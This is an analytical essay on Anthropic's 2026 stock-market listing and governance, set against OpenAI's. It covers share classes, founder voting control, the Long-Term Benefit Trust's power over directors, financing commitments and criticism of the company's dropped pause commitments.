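There is little sign that the transfer restrictions ever protected OpenAI's or Anthropic's mission. In no known case did a restriction stop an outsider who tried to buy enough voting shares to change either company's purpose. A buyer of ordinary shares could not easily have taken control anyway, because OpenAI's board answered to its nonprofit and Anthropic's trust was gaining the right to elect most directors. Potential acquirers may still have stayed away because they knew the board would refuse them. But OpenAI had itself chosen the investors who changed its structure by making their funding depend on the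 change.

Tender offers probably eased the pressure on OpenAI to go public. In October 2025 its staff sold $6.6 billion of the $10.3 billion of stock the company had authorised for sale. Eligibility rules may have held the total down, but the shortfall suggests that many people who could sell preferred to wait. A company whose employees can sell shares without a listing has more freedom to postpone one, and OpenAI has postponed its own to at least 2027.

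At Anthropic the effect is harder to judge. The company let staff sell in 2025, planned a second offer in February 2026 and listed nine months later. Each sale set a new price for everyone's remaining shares, and because of the caps, the value of the shares people could not sell grew much faster than the value of those they could. By August, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*, the company was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the listing, so the earlier sales had not satisfied them. Anthropic also needed enormous sums for computing, which could have led it to list even if no employee had wanted to sell.

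Large employee shareholdings may affect the mission more than outside buyers do. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, employees were expecting a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his removal put it in doubt. More than 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He did, and the offer went ahead early in 2024. The employees also had reasons besides money, since the board had barely explained itself, many of them admired Altman, and colleagues were pressing one another to sign. Nobody can say how many would have signed without the money at stake, but a board that puts the mission first should expect opposition from employees whose savings depend on the next sale.

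Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees who joined because they worried about AI might use that power to defend the mission against a careless trust. But they would have most of their own wealth in Anthropic's shares when they voted.

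## Anthropic's stock-market listing in 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. From that day the company could no longer choose who bought its ordinary shares. It had prepared by putting most of the power over its board and shareholder votes into two unlisted control shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, and the seven co-founders hold the other.

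### The offering

On 18 November, Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more. By the close on 20 November, Anthropic and a few existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The existing shareholders supplied 2% of the shares and received about $2 billion.

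Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock privately, at the same price, to Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. Anthropic could already have drawn on some of this money. Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced its earlier promise of $20 billion in financing by the same amount, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward a commitment to buy up to $5 billion of stock.

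News reports valued Anthropic at up to $1.5 trillion, a figure that includes shares it had not yet issued. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a "fully diluted" value of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, or about $1.49 trillion at $83. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) uses a narrower count from the 10 November filing, which lists 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering. Together with the extra shares that Anthropic sold, these are worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 a share. Much of the difference is options and stock awards that employees have not yet turned into shares.

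### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's founders would have had little voting power under a one-share, one-vote rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, among the smallest for a founder-CEO taking a company public in recent decades. Before the listing, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

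The table draws on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The "general vote" is the vote on matters put to shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Votes | Claim on profits | Holder | Transfer, conversion and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
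| A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | The public, founders and other investors | Listed on Nasdaq; does not convert |
| E | Only on "certain limited matters" | None | Employees other than the co-founders | Not listed |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
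| N | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Cannot be sold; no expiry date |

The share classes changed little between October and the listing. In its first filing, Anthropic planned to authorise Class E, the employees' class, when the offering was completed. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) moved this to immediately before completion, so the class would exist before the company had any public shareholders.

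### How the founders' share works

Class F casts however many votes it needs to make up 50.1% of the total. If all other shares cast 1,000 votes, Class F casts 1,000 × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1,004, and if Anthropic issued enough new stock to bring the other votes to 2,000, Class F would cast about 2,008. Anthropic can therefore keep selling stock to pay for computing without diluting the founders' control.

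Someone who bought every Class A share would still lose any general vote by 1,000 to 1,004. That rules out a hostile takeover through the stock market as long as Class F exists.

The seven members of the LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the share, so at least four must agree. Otherwise, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). For example, if Class A holders voted 700 to 300 for a proposal, Class F's 1,004 votes would split about 703 to 301, leaving the outcome unchanged. Public shareholders therefore have real power over a general vote only when the founders cannot reach a majority.

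The number of founders needed for a majority within the LLC also falls as founders leave. Once only three remain, two of them can direct 50.1% of the general vote. If one of those three leaves, Class F disappears after 90 days and Class A shareholders control the general vote.

*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that once Class F is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Craigslist staggered its board in the same way to keep eBay out. A buyer with most of the Class A votes could need up to three annual elections to win every seat that the trust does not fill, and even then would not have a majority of the board.

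### Keeping control while giving the money away

Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic. The gifts will not reduce the founders' voting power, because it comes from belonging to the LLC. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the Class F shares are voted.

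The seven founders together own about 1.68 billion shares, or roughly 13% of the total outstanding. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would own about 2.6% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general vote. If the company then lost $100 billion in value, they would bear about $2.6 billion of the loss. This could reassure someone who wants the founders to put safety ahead of profit, since restraint would cost them relatively little. An ordinary investor could object that the people in control would lose little from a mistake that ruined everyone else.

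Giving away shares does not necessarily transfer their votes, either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares held by two charities.

Anthropic also gave 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock and worth about $70 billion at the offering price, to a Public Benefit Fund. The fund cannot use the shares to vote against management. Like any other investor, it loses money when the share price falls, about $847 million for each $1 drop.

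### Partners' shares gain votes when sold

Zinner reports that after the offering and the private sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google owned 13.4%, before the banks' extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. Their Class N shares let them profit from Anthropic without voting on how to run it. The seven private buyers also received Class N shares.

The restriction applies to the partner and generally ends when the partner sells. If Anthropic had 9,000 Class A shares and a partner sold 1,000 Class N shares to an unaffiliated fund, the sold shares would become Class A shares with 1,000 votes. Class F's votes would rise from about 9,036 to 10,040, so the founders would still have 50.1%. The earlier Class A holders' combined share of the vote would fall from 49.9% to 44.9%, and the fund would have the other 5%.

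While Class F exists, such sales dilute other Class A shareholders but don't affect the founders' control. They could matter more after Class F ends, because Amazon and Google together hold more than a quarter of the company. A buyer of both stakes would have a large block of votes that neither seller could have cast.

In the October exhibits, Rijo also found a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. The stake is 14.6% in the final prospectus, which isn't necessarily a breach, because the two percentages may be based on different share counts. If the total includes all the shares that Anthropic might still issue, as in the $1.5 trillion valuation, Amazon's holding comes to about 11%.

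### Who chooses the seven directors

Accounts of the listing disagree on whether the trust elects three or four of Anthropic's seven directors. The disagreement comes down to one seat:

- The general vote elects three directors, so the founders choose them as long as most of the founders agree.
- The trust alone elects and removes three directors.
- The trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

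Zinner counts the last seat as one of the trust's, for a total of four, and notes the extra approval it requires. Ortutay counts it separately, calls it potentially tie-breaking, and reports that the founders are expected to control the committee. Both descriptions fit the rules, but Ortutay's shows more clearly who has power over the seat. If the trust's three directors and the founders' three disagree, the decision goes to someone both sides had to accept.

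The consent rule matters even more when the trust wants to remove directors. If the trustees conclude that the whole board has neglected safety, they can replace three directors on their own, one short of a majority, but they need the committee's consent to replace a fourth. The trust's three directors could not change the committee's membership by themselves either, because that ordinarily takes a majority vote of the board. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

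Anthropic could put a founder on the committee because of an exemption for "controlled companies". Nasdaq normally requires a listed company's nominating committee to be independent of management, but exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. According to KSL, the company is using the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president. The trust's power, which is meant to keep the board independent of insiders, therefore allows an insider to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

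In early October the trustees could still have restored their majority by filling their empty seat. If that is the seat they now need consent to fill, they can no longer do so alone.

The trustees remain a separate body that chooses its own new members by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee, and they can renew their one-year terms without limit. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had joined Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, leaving one of the five places vacant. Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise.

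Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could stop company decisions, but the trust can do so only indirectly. The prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they have to work through directors, and a director they elect is free to disagree with them.

### Who must agree to change the mission

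Neither the founders nor the trust, acting alone, can change Anthropic's purpose. Delaware law sets minimum approvals for the biggest decisions, and a company's charter can require more. The table applies those minimums to Anthropic's share classes, assuming all seven board seats are filled.

| Decision | Minimum approval | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending PBC status or changing the public benefit | Board majority, then a majority of the general vote | Four directors, or the founders |
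| Merging the company or selling nearly all its assets | Board majority, then a majority of the general vote | Four directors, or the founders |
| Amending the charter to weaken the trust's power to elect directors | The same two votes, plus a separate vote of Class T | Four directors, the founders, or the trust |
| Changing the trust agreement | Set by the agreement itself | The trustees, unless founders and employees together overrule them |

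Public shareholders cannot block any of these decisions unless the founders are split.

The trust is in a weaker position than the OpenAI Foundation, whose written consent OpenAI needs before it can change its mission or sell the company. Class T stock does not count in general votes, so the trust normally has to rely on four directors to vote against a sale or a new purpose, and the founders have a say over who the fourth is.

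Under the minimum rules alone, the three directors chosen by the founders and the one in the shared seat could therefore propose ending PBC status, and the founders could approve it, even if the trust's three other directors and every public shareholder objected. A merger poses the same danger to the trust itself, because it could replace the charter without a separate Class T vote.

Class E seems to be Anthropic's way of making such changes harder. Popular AI describes it as giving employees a vote on specified protections. If PBC status is one of those protections, the founders would have to persuade employees before giving it up.

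The employees' votes can also work against the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust, which suggests that the founders cannot do so alone. This resembles the shareholders' failsafe that Anthropic described in 2023, but on his reading people inside the company now hold most of that power.

There are sensible reasons for an override. Trustees choose their own successors, so a trust that went badly wrong could otherwise continue indefinitely. Employees also understand the technology better than almost anyone else. But the override would be easiest to use when the trustees opposed a popular chief executive. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 90% of employees sided with Altman against the board that had fired him.

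Anthropic has also considered what should happen if Class T stock ends up with somebody who does not share its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. Like any PBC's directors, they would then have a duty to weigh the mission, but nobody independent could replace them if they gave it little weight.

### An early sale by the finance chief

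On 27 November, eight days after trading began, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares. A conventional 180-day lock-up would have kept him from selling until mid-May 2027, so either Anthropic's terms must have released some of his stock early or the banks waived the restriction for him.

Rao (2026), in *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*, disclosed the details to the SEC. He used options to buy the shares at $1.299 each and sold them the same day:

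- 564,000 shares at an average of $90.00 came to $50.8 million.
- 266,000 shares at an average of $91.87 came to $24.4 million.
- After he paid $1.1 million to exercise the options, he had about $74.1 million before tax.

This was roughly 5% of his total holding. He kept about 2 million shares and stock awards and options on another 11.1 million, and a trust he controls held options on 1.5 million more. At $90 a share, what remained was worth about $1.3 billion, though some of it had not yet vested.

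An early release lets a listed company's shares reach the market gradually, so that the price does not fall when everyone's restriction ends on one day. It also gives employees some of the cash they could previously get only through a tender offer, and they no longer need the company to approve a buyer.

Rao's case also shows what employees have at stake when they vote. He is not a co-founder, so he belongs to the group for which Anthropic created Class E shares. These pay nothing, but every $1 increase in the share price adds more than $14 million to the value of his other holdings. Few of his colleagues own as much, but many will have most of their savings in the company if they are ever asked to choose between the founders and the trust.

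### What Anthropic told investors about profit and safety

In its October filing, Anthropic warned public shareholders that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". It also called its governance structure "novel" and set out the directors' balancing duty. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 therefore had notice of the terms. Craigslist's founders lost to eBay partly because they had taken its money without any such understanding.

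The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played these dangers down. He complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it understates how much the company would give up for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Legal convention may explain some of this, since lawyers write prospectuses to limit liability and tend to make every risk sound routine. But a company that expects to give up profit for safety has good reason to say so before it takes investors' money, because they will have less cause to complain afterwards.

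The November amendments showed that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion between July and September, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars.

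About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after the end of September. The $117 billion from the listing covers that, but it is only 13% of the long-term total. The company will have to get the rest from customers, lenders or further share sales.

These obligations put pressure on Anthropic that no control share can remove. Suppliers' contracts set the conditions on which Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Broadcom offers up to $42 billion in notes to cover the rent on chips, at 9% compound interest, so an unpaid debt would double in about eight years. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic. Even so, a board that wanted to delay a profitable model for a year would have to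 consider whether the company could still meet its revenue targets and pay for its chips.

### The case for insulation, and the objections

Anthropic argues that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have run the company since 2021 and have promised to give away most of their wealth. Without Class F, investors who had never shared their concerns could vote them off the board. Only the trust could then stop the new directors and shareholders from dropping the company's purpose, and its powers have never been tested in a serious dispute.

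The structure is also fairly common among newly listed technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

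The returns do not prove that insulation makes companies better. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are eager to buy shares, so these companies might have done well without insulation. Shareholder returns are also a poor guide to whether a company kept its promises to the public.

Critics object that the structure entrenches the founders. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes the LLC as aimed at the common good but also as insulating the company's leaders from market forces. The share that stops investors from making Anthropic more reckless would also stop them from making it more careful. Even if every public shareholder thought the founders were taking unacceptable risks, together they could not elect a single director. The listing makes it easier for them to sue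 over the balancing duty, but the safe harbor would protect most of the board's decisions.

The founders' good intentions do not fully answer this objection. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" in which people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and that someone immersed in them might not ask the right questions about public benefit. Unlike profit, the benefit of humanity has no agreed measure, so Anthropic's leaders could sincerely report that they had succeeded at their mission when, by an outsider's standard, they had failed.

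Gadinis thinks the listing itself is a partial remedy, because a public company has to publish its finances and will face questions from analysts and journalists that a private company could ignore. He thinks this incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the formal safeguards. Anthropic's filings in October and November partly support him, because they revealed losses, supplier contracts and voting rules that outsiders had been guessing at. Disclosure gives people better grounds for criticism, but shareholders who dislike what they learn can do little except sell their shares.

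### The dropped pause commitments and the November statement

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter.

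The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus supports the claim that Anthropic is racing. He describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to develop better AI, and notes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Anthropic would reply that there is no contradiction, since a careful company that expects somebody to build dangerous technology may want to build it before a careless one does.

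The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its unilateral commitments to pause. Under a 2023 policy, it had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards. It said the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

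Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but will slow development of the most powerful AI only if the rest of the industry does too.

This is a serious argument, and a pause by one company might well achieve little. But it applies to almost any expensive form of restraint, because there is nearly always a competitor who would not exercise it. Unlike the new position, the old commitment also let outsiders know in advance when Anthropic would have to stop, so they could check whether it did.

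Anthropic said it dropped the commitments because of competition from other developers, which Class F does not protect the founders against. Shareholder pressure does not explain the decision. In February Anthropic was still private, and the founders were already running it. The commitments were company policy, not part of the charter, so dropping them required no shareholder vote. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April.
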